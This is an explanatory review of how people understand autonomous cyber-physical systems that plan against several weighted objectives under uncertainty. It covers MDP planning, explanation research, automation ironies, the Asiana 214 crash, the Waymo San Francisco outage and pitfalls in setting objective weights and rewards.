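# Human understanding of autonomous cyber-physical systems that balance several objectives under uncertainty

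## Systems that plan for themselves and the people who rely on them

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and controls physical equipment. Examples include delivery robots, self-driving cars, electricity grids and water treatment plants. The glossary entry *cyber physical systems*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives two definitions. One comes from a 2019 international standard and requires only that computation and physical parts together define how the system behaves. The other also counts people among the interacting components, which suits this subject better because someone nearly always gives these systems their tasks, watches them run or repairs them.

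More and more cyber-physical systems choose their own actions. A robot or ship has to trade speed against safety or energy use, usually when the outcome of an action is uncertain. The people around it often cannot tell why it chose one action over another. In *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019) gave several reasons why these systems are becoming harder to understand. The physical processes they control are getting more complicated. Their software is distributed, and the set of connected parts changes during operation, as when cars move around or a power supplier disconnects from the grid. Many systems also learn and adapt while they run, so a person who understood one last month may not understand it today.

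### How a system adapts itself

A self-adaptive system monitors itself and its surroundings and changes its own behaviour to keep meeting its goals. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a managed system that does the work in the world, such as flying, pumping or delivering, and a managing system that monitors and adjusts the managed one.

Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, set out what became the usual design for the managing part. They worked at IBM and were writing about corporate computer installations, which were becoming too complex for even skilled staff to configure and repair. They proposed a loop of four steps (monitor, analyse, plan, execute) around a shared store of knowledge, which engineers now call MAPE-K.

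*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) illustrates the loop with a drone. The monitor step collects data on the drone's condition and surroundings, such as battery charge and wind. The analyse step checks the data against the goals and decides whether the drone must change its behaviour. If so, the plan step works out how, which may mean abandoning the mission and landing safely, and the execute step carries out the plan. All the steps store their results in the knowledge component and exchange information through it. Someone on the ground sees only the landing and cannot tell whether a low battery, a gust or a faulty sensor caused it.

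Kephart and Chess predicted that people would care about the movements of data inside a self-managing system about as little as they care about the routing of a phone call. But people would still have to set the system's goals, and Kephart and Chess warned that the power of the automation would "greatly magnify the consequences" of any mistake in them. Such a mistake would be hard to trace because goals affect behaviour only indirectly. Even an instruction as plain as "maximize utility" requires someone to write down a complicated function of many attributes, which they may get wrong.

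### End users, operators and engineers

Who is in a position to notice such a mistake, and to do something about it, depends on the person's role.

An end user gives the system tasks. Someone who sends a robot across the building with a parcel mainly needs to know whether the robot's plan serves their own priorities. They can accept the plan, cancel it or restate their priorities, but they usually cannot open the planning software and would gain little from doing so.

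Operators supervise a running system and can pause it or take over. To do so in time, they need to know what the system is doing, what it will do next and how reliable its predictions are. Because they have little time, an explanation that would work well an hour after an event may be useless during it.

Engineers, who build or repair the system, have more time and tools than the other two audiences. They want to trace behaviour back to a line of code, a sensor or a wrong number in a model, and they can then change it. They often ask for long technical logs that would overwhelm the other audiences.

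Other papers group people a little differently. Greenyer and colleagues add insurers, lawyers and auditors, who get involved after something has gone wrong. Li and colleagues group people by what they do in a self-adaptive system that otherwise runs on its own: state preferences, supervise, or share the work. One person can hold two roles, such as someone who both uses and repairs a robot vacuum cleaner.

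### A robot with three aims

Much of the research on this problem uses the example of a mobile robot driving through an office building. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University, describes it in detail. The robot makes deliveries and has to reach its destination quickly, avoid collisions, and keep out of areas where it would disturb people. Its software has a map of the building that shows where obstacles are, how densely they are placed, and whether each area is public, semi-private or private. The robot can drive at full or half speed.

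A quality attribute is a measurable concern that the system optimises. The robot's three quality attributes are travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. Travel time has a standard unit, the minute, and collisions are events that can be counted. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so the designer has to make up a scale, with a small penalty for driving through a semi-private area and a larger one for a private area.

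To plan, the software needs a model of what could happen. A state describes the situation at one moment, here the robot's location and speed setting. An action is something the robot can do in a state, here moving to a neighbouring location or changing speed. An action can have several possible results. If the robot drives at full speed past obstacles, it may or may not hit one. The model gives each result an outcome probability, and a collision is more likely where the obstacles are close together. This kind of model, called a Markov decision process (MDP), consists of states, actions, outcome probabilities and costs.

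The planner uses the MDP to compute a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state the system may reach. Unlike a list of directions, a policy also covers the states that arise when things go badly. The policy for a small building could be printed out. For realistic systems, *Explaining quality attribute tradeoffs in automated planning for self-adaptive systems* (Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues, 2023) mentions models with hundreds of thousands of states, which would make the table too long for anyone to read.

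Because outcomes are uncertain, the planner compares policies by expected cost, which is the average cost over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Suppose a policy takes the robot at full speed past three spots cluttered with boxes. At each spot there is a one in ten chance of a single collision, and a collision does not end the trip. The expected number of collisions is then 0.3 per trip, or about three in every ten trips.

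For a long trip the planner gets the expected total of a quality attribute step by step. Write π for the policy, so that π(s) is the action it gives in state s. Then

J(s) = QA(s, π(s)) + Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · J(s′)

where QA is the expected amount that one action adds, P is the outcome probability, and the sum runs over every state s′ that could come next. In words: the expected total from here is what the next action adds, plus the average of the expected totals from wherever the robot might end up. The recursion stops at the goal, where nothing more is added.

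That yields three totals per policy, in three different currencies. To get a single score, the designer gives each quality attribute a weight, a number that sets how much it counts. Sukkerd and colleagues write the cost of one action as

C(s,a) = Σᵢ kᵢ · QAᵢ(s,a)

To calculate C, the cost of taking action *a* in state *s*, the planner multiplies the expected amount that the action adds to each quality attribute by that attribute's weight and adds up the products. It then looks for the policy with the lowest expected total cost over the whole trip.

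The weights work like exchange rates. With a weight of 1 per minute and 10 per collision, the planner will accept up to ten extra minutes to avoid one expected collision, or one extra minute to avoid a tenth of one. Wohlrab and colleagues make the same kind of trade-off by maximising utility. They turn each concern into a utility between 0 and 1, where higher is better, and use weights that sum to 1. Choosing a collision weight of 10 or 50 expresses the priorities of someone who is often not the end user, and nothing in the building determines which number is right.

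A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy beats it on one quality attribute without being worse on another. As long as all the weights are positive, the planner always chooses a Pareto-optimal policy. If another policy were faster and no worse on collisions or intrusiveness, its weighted sum would be lower, and the planner would have picked it. But there are usually several Pareto-optimal policies, perhaps a quick, intrusive one and a slow, discreet one, so a plan can be Pareto-optimal and still be wrong for the person who asked for it. Wohlrab and colleagues point out that choosing among these policies takes human preferences.

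### The problem and where it came from

Zhao and Sukkerd (2019) write in *Interactive Explanation for Planning-Based Systems* that as cyber-physical systems become more autonomous, the people who interact with them find their behaviour harder to understand, especially when a system must optimise several quality objectives at once and act under uncertainty. They attribute the difficulty to behaviour generated by an automated planner. If a programmer has written "turn left at the lift", people can look up the rule or ask the programmer about it. When a planner generates the same turn, nobody has written a rule for it, and the reason lies in the weights, the probabilities and all the other policies that came out worse.

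Their paper was a short work-in-progress report for a conference in Montreal that April. It proposed letting end users ask "why" and "why not" about particular behaviours, and answering with contrastive explanations, which show why the system chose one behaviour over a stated alternative.

The idea was about a year old by then. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2018), in *Towards Explainable Multi-Objective Probabilistic Planning*, had argued at a workshop in Gothenburg that the reasoning behind automated planning is opaque to end users, who therefore cannot calibrate their confidence that the system is working properly. They proposed a method that generates a verbal account of a plan from its objectives and its trade-offs, and demonstrated it on a mobile robot. (A test with human participants followed in 2020.)

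A person's confidence is calibrated when it is high where their judgement of the system is right and low where it is wrong. Much of the writing on explanation gives trust, rather than calibration, as the aim. If a robot's weights on its objectives do not match what its user wants, an explanation that makes the user trust the robot more does harm.

Between the two papers, in January 2019, researchers from several branches of software engineering met for five days at Schloss Dagstuhl, a conference centre in Germany. Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, who edited the seminar's report, covered much more than planning robots. They wanted to know why a system responded as it did, how it would react to a given input, how a user could get it to achieve a certain goal, and what caused a failure and how to reproduce it. They observed that research on these questions already existed, but the communities doing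 it were only weakly connected, and people at the seminar used the word "explainability" in different senses.

### What counts as an explanation

One of the seminar's working groups tried to define its terms, using a car's navigation system as a test case. The system has to find the quickest way home. At some point its route leaves the freeway, follows a slower road and rejoins the freeway at the next opportunity. This seems absurd to the driver, but the system has received a traffic message about an accident on the stretch it skips. The complete message log contains that information and would satisfy an engineer. An average driver would struggle to understand the log, but would immediately understand an accident symbol on the map. The group concluded that an explanation is always *for* someone. Under its definition, a representation of some information explains a matter to a target group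 if working through it makes any typical member of that group understand the matter.

Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, compared this definition with three later ones and merged them. In their version, an explanation is a piece of information that contributes to a representative of a target group understanding something, in a given context and with a given goal. They chose "contributes to" over the stronger "makes" because explaining usually takes several exchanges. They included the goal because the same person may want different things at different times, such as reassurance one day and a lower energy bill the next.

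Leue and colleagues give the example of a smart coffee machine. A man tries several times to order a coffee and gives up. Later, an app on his phone tells him that the machine was still cleaning itself. As the app shows, the system that gives an explanation can be separate from the one it explains. Leue and colleagues call a system that explains itself self-explainable.

Towards the end of the paper, Leue and colleagues tighten the definition to require that the information be provably correct and measurably helpful, since a fluent but false reason leaves a person worse off than silence. The tighter definition is hard for existing systems to meet, so for now only the looser one is usable. Leue and colleagues themselves note that models of a system's surroundings are idealisations, which makes complete correctness a problem. Measurable help is also hard to establish, as Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde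 (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, reviewed 105 studies and found no accepted standard for evaluating self-explanation.

The same review distinguishes explaining what a system did from exposing the inside of an AI model, which is what the field of explainable AI mostly does. Explainable AI might show, for instance, which pixels of a medical scan weighed most in a neural network's diagnosis. Beyer and colleagues do not accept such a heatmap as an explanation, because the viewer still has to work out how the pixels, the disease and the diagnosis are related. By their definition, an explanation of behaviour must name the behaviour, the circumstances that led to it and at least one reason, and it may or may not refer to the system's internals. They counted only 24 of the 105 studies as work on systems that generate such explanations while running,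 and they admit that they counted somewhat generously.

Systems that act over time raise a further difficulty. In their 2026 overview, *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues point out that a method that identifies the inputs behind a single action does not show how that action serves the long-term objective or how the system plans to deal with the consequences. For example, a robot may slow down in an empty corridor because of what is round the corner.

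The delivery robot also shows that a planner can be opaque to end users without being a black box. Its planner contains no neural network, and an engineer can open a file and read every state, probability and weight, but this does not help the end user understand the planner.

Baier and colleagues distinguish three things that may need explaining: the sequence of decisions, the algorithm that produced it, and the environment as the system's model represents it. An end user will mostly ask about the decisions, while an engineer may care about the algorithm. The environment is easy to forget. Suppose a robot avoids a corridor because its map still shows boxes that somebody cleared away last week. An accurate account of how it balances speed against collisions would not reveal that the map needs correcting.

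## How growing autonomy weakens an operator's understanding

Someone who walked down that corridor every day would know that the boxes had gone, but an operator watching a dozen robots on a screen probably would not. The better the robots run, the less reason the operator has to go and look. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this kind of problem mainly in process plants, where a controller holds temperatures and flows at their targets and a person sits in a control room in case something goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that automating such a plant can add to the problems with its human operator.

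Designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can. Operators then get the tasks the designers couldn't automate, usually with little support. Mostly they have to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.

### Losing practice

Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which operators moved a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature. Experienced operators moved it smoothly to the target with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the target. An experienced operator who has spent a long time only watching may control the plant like a beginner. They then cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators also usually take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal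 operation.

Knowledge of the plant fades in a similar way. People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they remember best what they use often. Bainbridge did not expect classroom teaching to replace this practice. Some people at the time worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, operators on the night shift would take over and run the process by hand unless a manager was there.

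Operators also need to know what the plant is doing right now. Someone running it by hand knows the latest readings and has already worked out what will probably happen next and what to do about it. This picture takes time to build, so manual operators used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Researchers now call it situation awareness, meaning an understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An operator who has just been called to the controls by an alarm has to act without it.

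Watching more carefully does little to help. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

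### Seeing results instead of reasons

Bainbridge argued that monitoring a computer's decisions is an "impossible task", even for an operator who could stay alert all day. A computer can make a fully specified decision faster than a person and take more factors into account, so no person can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the designers automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what the operator should base that judgement on.

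The delivery robot's operator is in this position. A left turn looks equally acceptable whether the weights behind it are right or badly wrong.

Bainbridge advised that if people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. This is a serious drawback for an optimising planner, because its advantage is that it can consider more policies than a person could.

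A good controller can also hide a problem. If a tank has a slow leak, the controller may open the inlet valve a little further each hour, keeping the displayed level normal until the valve is fully open and the level drops. For this reason, Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously rather than degrade gracefully. Self-adaptive systems conflict with this advice because they are designed to keep meeting their goals as conditions get worse. Unless such a system also reports how much it is compensating, its operator may learn of the problem only when the system can no longer adapt.

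*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument based on other people's studies, some of which found benefits from automation. In one, an autopilot improved overall control in a complicated cockpit simulator, although people did better by hand when they had only one thing to control. Bainbridge took this to mean that automation helps most when the workload is high.

### Losing track of the mode

An airliner's autopilot has many modes, and the same button or lever can have different effects depending on which one is active. A mode error happens when a person does something that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. A simple device changes mode only when somebody changes it, but modern cockpit systems can also change mode on their own when the aircraft reaches a certain height, or as a side effect of something the pilot did for another reason.

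In the NASA report *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) studied how pilots worked with the flight management system, the computer that guides an airliner along its route. "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?", one of the papers in the report, argues that the growth of automation calls for a new understanding of mode error. Pilots now have to track what the automation is doing as well as what the aircraft is doing. When they lose track, the aircraft does something they did not expect, which researchers call an automation surprise.

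In the report's opening chapter, Woods adds that poorly fitting technology tends to place extra demands on people at the busiest or most critical times. For example, a pilot may have hours to spare over an ocean, then have to sort out a confusing mode a few minutes before landing.

This happened on Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 that crashed at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the approach in its 2014 report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall*. The weather was clear, but the radio signal that normally guides aircraft down the correct slope was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent largely for themselves. They misjudged it, and the aircraft was well above the normal path five nautical miles from the runway.

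To get down faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew has set. They had set 3,000 feet, in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was already lower than that, so the autopilot began to climb. The pilot switched it off and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. As a side effect, the autothrottle, which normally adjusts the engines to hold a chosen speed, changed to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. That pilot, the instructor in the other seat and a third pilot who was observing all failed to notice the change.

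At 500 feet the engines were still idling and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have been right. A glance at the speed would have been reassuring, because it had just fallen to the correct 137 knots, but it kept falling. The crew noticed the problem at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so. It hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three passengers died and 49 people suffered serious injuries.

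The NTSB put the crew's handling of the approach first among the causes, including their poor monitoring of airspeed and their delay in abandoning the landing. It listed fatigue as a contributing factor, along with the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had not described adequately. The pilot flying misunderstood how the two systems worked together. The airline's policy encouraged full use of automation and did not encourage flying by hand, and the NTSB thought that more practice flying by hand might have helped this pilot notice the falling speed and add power. Because the accident had so many causes, we cannot tell from it how much mode confusion matters on its own, but it shows how lost practice and a hidden change of mode can combine within a few minutes.

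### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

Boeing's engineers knew every mode of the autothrottle and what would trigger it, so better manuals could have explained HOLD to the crew beforehand. Bencomo, Welsh and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *Self-explanation in adaptive systems* that this may be impossible with a self-adaptive system. Its behaviour can be emergent, arising from how its parts and surroundings interact while it runs, without any programmer having specified it. Such behaviour is hard to predict and can surprise the developers as well as the customers.

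Bencomo and colleagues thought that a self-adaptive system should explain itself to earn its customers' confidence and to help developers clear up surprises during testing and maintenance. They proposed that the system keep a model of its goals while running, and use this model to explain how its current behaviour meets its requirements and why it chose that way of meeting them. The requirements may emerge at run time, which complicates this. They had results only from early experiments. Most work on self-explanation was still conceptual in 2026, according to Beyer and colleagues.

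Emergent behaviour also makes simulator practice, the usual remedy for lost skill, less effective. Bainbridge noted that instructors cannot simulate faults they do not know about, and can teach only general problem-solving strategies for them. If the system adapts as it runs, its normal behaviour may also drift from what operators practised on the simulator.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

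The evidence so far is mostly argument and one accident. Experimenters have tried to measure the loss of understanding by varying the degree of automation. They commonly divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation rises when a machine does more of the work within a stage or takes over a later stage as well. For example, a system that diagnoses and repairs a fault has a higher degree of automation than one that only highlights it.

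In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and two co-authors pooled 18 studies of the degree of automation (DOA) in a meta-analysis. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a later paper by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes the result. Higher degrees of automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and worse performance when the automation failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

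The studies measured very different things, so the meta-analysis used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and show how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another. The degree of automation had an average correlation of 0.51 with routine performance, −0.34 with performance when people had to do the main task by hand after a breakdown, and −0.29 with situation awareness. The benefit was more consistent than the harm. The harm seemed most likely to appear when the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, as every system that plans its own behaviour does.

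Results from single experiments are more mixed. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people benefited most when a machine carried out the task, but only in normal conditions. When the machine failed, those who had not been carrying out the task themselves recovered less well. Yet participants' situation awareness was higher when the machine chose among the options.

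Few of the 18 studies had observed real operators doing complex work, as Wickens and colleagues acknowledge. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested the effect with expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. According to Wickens and colleagues, the crews tested a plant's pressure relief system using computerised procedures. They worked manually and with three degrees of automation, with eight crews in each condition. The experimenters staged a failure in which a valve did not close.

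The degree of automation made no significant difference to how well the crews dealt with the valve. Situation awareness, as Jamieson and Skraaning measured it, even improved as automation increased. They concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers" of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, mainly because the valve had failed and the automation had not. The lumberjack effect concerns people who lose the help they have come to rely on, whereas these crews still had procedures that worked. The measure of situation awareness was also a problem. Operators had to say which readings were important at a given moment, and someone can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews' own ratings did show the out-of-the-loop problems that the model predicts, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave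 these little weight. Eight crews may also have been too few to reveal a real difference, and the study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during the failure.

The objection about the valve is good, but Jamieson and Skraaning's result is still useful. Operators often have to deal with broken equipment while the software works normally, and in that situation more automation may do no harm. The experiment did not test how the same crews would have managed if the procedures had included a wrong step.

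Later work has not settled the matter. Tao (2021) also studied computerised nuclear procedures, in this case for emergencies, and found that high automation gave good performance and lower mental workload but reduced situation awareness. That agrees with the meta-analysis and conflicts with Jamieson and Skraaning. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed. For instance, some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with partial automation on, while some found about the same mental workload as in manual driving. Wickens and colleagues themselves call the effect an open question for real workplaces, and in 2024 researchers were still arguing about what should count as a failure of automation.

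### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has removed the human driver from the car. When the driving software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a remote worker, whom Waymo calls an agent. The question might be which lane an odd row of traffic cones is meant to close. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), an agent can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, look at a 3D picture of what the car has detected around it, and rewind the recording. The agent can answer the question or suggest a path, which the software can reject, but does not drive the car.

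Waymo's agents do not continuously monitor any car, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026). In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Waymo added that an exchange typically lasts only seconds, after which the agent returns to a general pool and waits for a request from another car. Agents therefore see a car only when it requests help, and have to use the recording to reconstruct what led up to the request.

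On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also sent a request to a human agent to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and for some hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above normal and answers took longer. Some cars waited for answers at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

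Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that the total includes cars merely stuck in traffic. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), an earlier account by Waymo, reports that the company's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

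The city's account is harsher. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters heading to two fires, including the one at the substation. It also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but Waymo's figure is 829 cars, so SFCTA probably confused stops with vehicles. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the head of the emergency department testified at a city hearing in March 2026 that staff had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one staff member had spent 53 minutes on hold.

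These accounts describe too many questions for the available staff, and none describes an agent misjudging a dark intersection. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The episode is therefore weak evidence that remote staff misunderstand individual cars, but better evidence about the fleet as a whole. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was new and smaller, and they had worked during smaller outages. A brief wait matters little when only one car requests confirmation. That evening, the effect of each wait depended on how many other cars were also waiting, which an agent looking through one car's cameras would not see.

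Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which suggests that its staff had no such warning in December. The accounts do not reveal how many requests were waiting at the worst point, or whether agents could see the length of the queue. Nor do they mention agents being able to see why the software was unsure about a particular intersection. (Whether better displays would help is a subject for later.)

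Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional outage. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Chinmay Jain, a product director at the company, explained that cars in such an area no longer need to contact an agent about traffic lights that are out. That should prevent another backlog of requests, but agents will get less practice at dark intersections and will presumably be left with the harder cases. Bainbridge warned that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

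Remote agents sometimes give vehicles wrong information. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on seven companies by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites an NTSB investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The car's software could have rejected the information but did not. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in, so outsiders cannot tell how much practice those staff get.

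## Why a plan with several objectives and uncertain outcomes is hard to read

A remote agent at Waymo sees a few seconds of one car's behaviour before moving on to the next request. More time would help, but a plan that balances several objectives is hard to understand even after hours of study. The policy covers many more situations than anyone will see, and the weights on the objectives are hard to interpret. The planner compares totals that are averages over runs that may differ a great deal, and some of those totals are in units that the designer made up.

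### One run shows little of a policy

Suppose the delivery robot works in a building with 50 locations and has two speed settings, which makes 100 states. If the planner must also allow for every combination of ten doors being open or shut, there are 102,400 states. A trip of 30 moves passes through at most 31 of them, or 0.03%. The policy also gives an action for every other state, but someone watching the trip sees none of those actions.

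The states that people most want to know about tend to be rare. On the earlier route past three cluttered spots, the robot has a one in ten chance of a collision at each spot, so about 73% of trips (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) involve no collision. Most people who watch a single trip therefore do not find out whether the robot slows down after hitting something. Someone would have to watch about 300 trips to have a 95% chance of seeing a situation that arises in one trip in a hundred. The drawback of Waymo's confirmation checks, for instance, became obvious only during a big outage.

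People generalise from what they see, often correctly. A robot that has gone round three private offices will probably go round a fourth. But people watching the robot cannot tell how much the planner would sacrifice on its other objectives to avoid an office, because a small weight on intrusiveness and a very large one can produce the same route.

### The same weights on different scales

An example from Wohlrab and colleagues suggests that showing people the weights does not solve that problem, although the example has only two routes and a robot that always drives at the same speed.

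Of the two routes, route A is shorter but goes through a private area and a semi-private one. On scales where lower is better, it scores 3.414 for travel time, 1 for collisions (because one stretch is partly blocked) and 3 for intrusiveness. Route B avoids those areas but is longer and has a fully blocked stretch, so it scores 4, 2 and 0. Wohlrab and colleagues turn each score into a utility by dividing it by the highest score for that objective on any available route and subtracting the result from 1. Route A then has utilities of 0.147 for time, 0.5 for collisions and 0 for intrusiveness, while route B has 0, 0 and 1.

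If all three weights are equal, route B beats route A by 0.333 to 0.215. Route A is faster and has fewer collisions, so someone who asked for the three aims to count equally might well be puzzled. Wohlrab and colleagues ask why the planner would choose B here and whether that choice is what people need.

The point at which the planner switches routes follows from their numbers. Route A scores 0.1465 times the time weight plus 0.5 times the collision weight, and route B simply scores the intrusiveness weight. As the weights sum to 1, route A wins when

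1.1465 · w_time + 1.5 · w_collision > 1

Someone who cares only about time and intrusiveness would therefore have to put more than 87% of the weight on time for the robot to take the faster route. Few people would guess this threshold from the weights alone.

With equal weights, the difference in time between the two routes has about a seventh of the influence of the difference in intrusiveness, because the two utilities are scaled differently. A trip would have to take no time to get a time utility of 1, so the time utility varies only between 0 and 0.147 on these routes, while the intrusiveness utility varies between 0 and 1.

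The following calculation uses the same costs but does not come from the paper. Another common way to scale an attribute is to give the worst available route a 0 and the best a 1. Route A then gets a 1 on time and collisions and a 0 on intrusiveness, and route B gets the reverse. With equal weights, route A now scores higher, 0.667 to 0.333.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Costs (time, collisions, intrusiveness) | 3.414, 1, 3 | 4, 2, 0 |
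| Utilities as 1 minus cost over worst cost | 0.147, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Score with equal weights | 0.215 | **0.333** |
| Utilities from worst route (0) to best route (1) | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Score with equal weights | **0.667** | 0.333 |

The robot takes a different route even though the building and the weights are the same in both cases. "Equally important" therefore has no meaning until someone fixes the scales. Exchange rates are easier to interpret, because a user could look at one and say that it was wrong. With equal weights, the planner will add up to two units of travel time to avoid one collision point on the first scale, but only up to 0.586 on the second.

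Neither scale is the correct one, and both depend on which routes happen to be available. Suppose the building also has a route C that is as slow and as blocked as B but goes through three private offices, for 6 points of intrusiveness. The planner would never choose C, because B is better on intrusiveness and no worse on anything else. But the worst intrusiveness is now 6, so on the first scale route A's intrusiveness utility rises from 0 to 0.5. Its score with equal weights rises to 0.382, and it beats B. Opening a door to a route that the robot will never take can thus change the route that it does take. (The remedy that Wohlrab and colleagues propose, running the planner with many different weights and summarising the results, comes up later.)

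### Specialists and their weights

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines whether the people who set the weights understood them, in research on self-driving cars that learn by trial and error. Such a car learns to maximise its total reward. The reward function is a cost function with the sign reversed, and it usually has the same kind of weights.

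Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Of the nine published reward functions with enough detail to calculate both totals, seven gave the crash the higher score. The designers presumably did not want that, but they had set the reward for progress and the penalty for a crash separately, and a reader can't tell from either number alone which car scores higher.

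Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash before each of the nine reward functions would score staying parked above driving. Even the strictest would score driving higher for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard. Mild penalties can also be practical, since a car that learns under a severe one may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

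Eight of the research teams explained how they had set their weights. All eight had used trial and error, adjusting the function until the car's behaviour looked satisfactory. They were therefore judging the weights by watching runs, which shows little about rare events such as crashes.

A list of weights can mislead in other ways too. If one attribute penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs, damage to the car counts twice, and its real weight is higher than either listed weight. An attribute the designer left out, such as passenger comfort, has a weight of zero but doesn't appear on the list.

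Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, to set eight weights for a simulated spacecraft that had to land between two flags. The attributes had such different scales that equal weights would not have worked. Participants watched pairs of landings, knew which one an expert preferred, and could see after each adjustment whether their weights gave that landing the higher total. Five of them had only this information. They adjusted their weights 50 times on average, and controllers trained with those weights landed on the pad in 20% of attempts. The other six also saw a single score for how well their weights agreed with the expert overall, and their controllers landed on the pad in 63% of attempts. With groups this small, the size of the gap is very uncertain, but 20% is a poor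 result for people who work with these methods.

People may find it easier to compare outcomes than to choose numerical weights. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes asking "would you rather" questions about pairs of imaginary trips, with each question chosen so that the answer rules out about half of the remaining possible weights. In theory this takes few questions, but the paper is purely theoretical. People would also need to answer consistently, because one careless answer could permanently rule out the right weights.

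### Averages and single runs

Even if the weights are exactly right, the planner applies them to averages. The robot in the study by Sukkerd and colleagues can tell its user that "the expected number of collisions is 0.8". No run has 0.8 collisions, and very different plans can have the same average.

Suppose a robot has one plan that leads to a single bump in 80% of runs and another that leads to eight bumps in 10% of runs, with no bumps in the remaining runs. Both plans average 0.8 bumps per run. If the robot is carrying a glass instrument that any bump will break, the first plan breaks it in 80% of runs and the second in 10%. If the packaging can take three bumps, the first plan never breaks the instrument, while the second still does so in 10% of runs. Someone who pays a fixed sum to repair the robot after every bump has no reason to prefer either plan. Because 0.8 looks like a probability,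 a reader may also take it to mean an 80% chance of a collision, which is right for the first plan but far too high for the second, where the chance is 10%.

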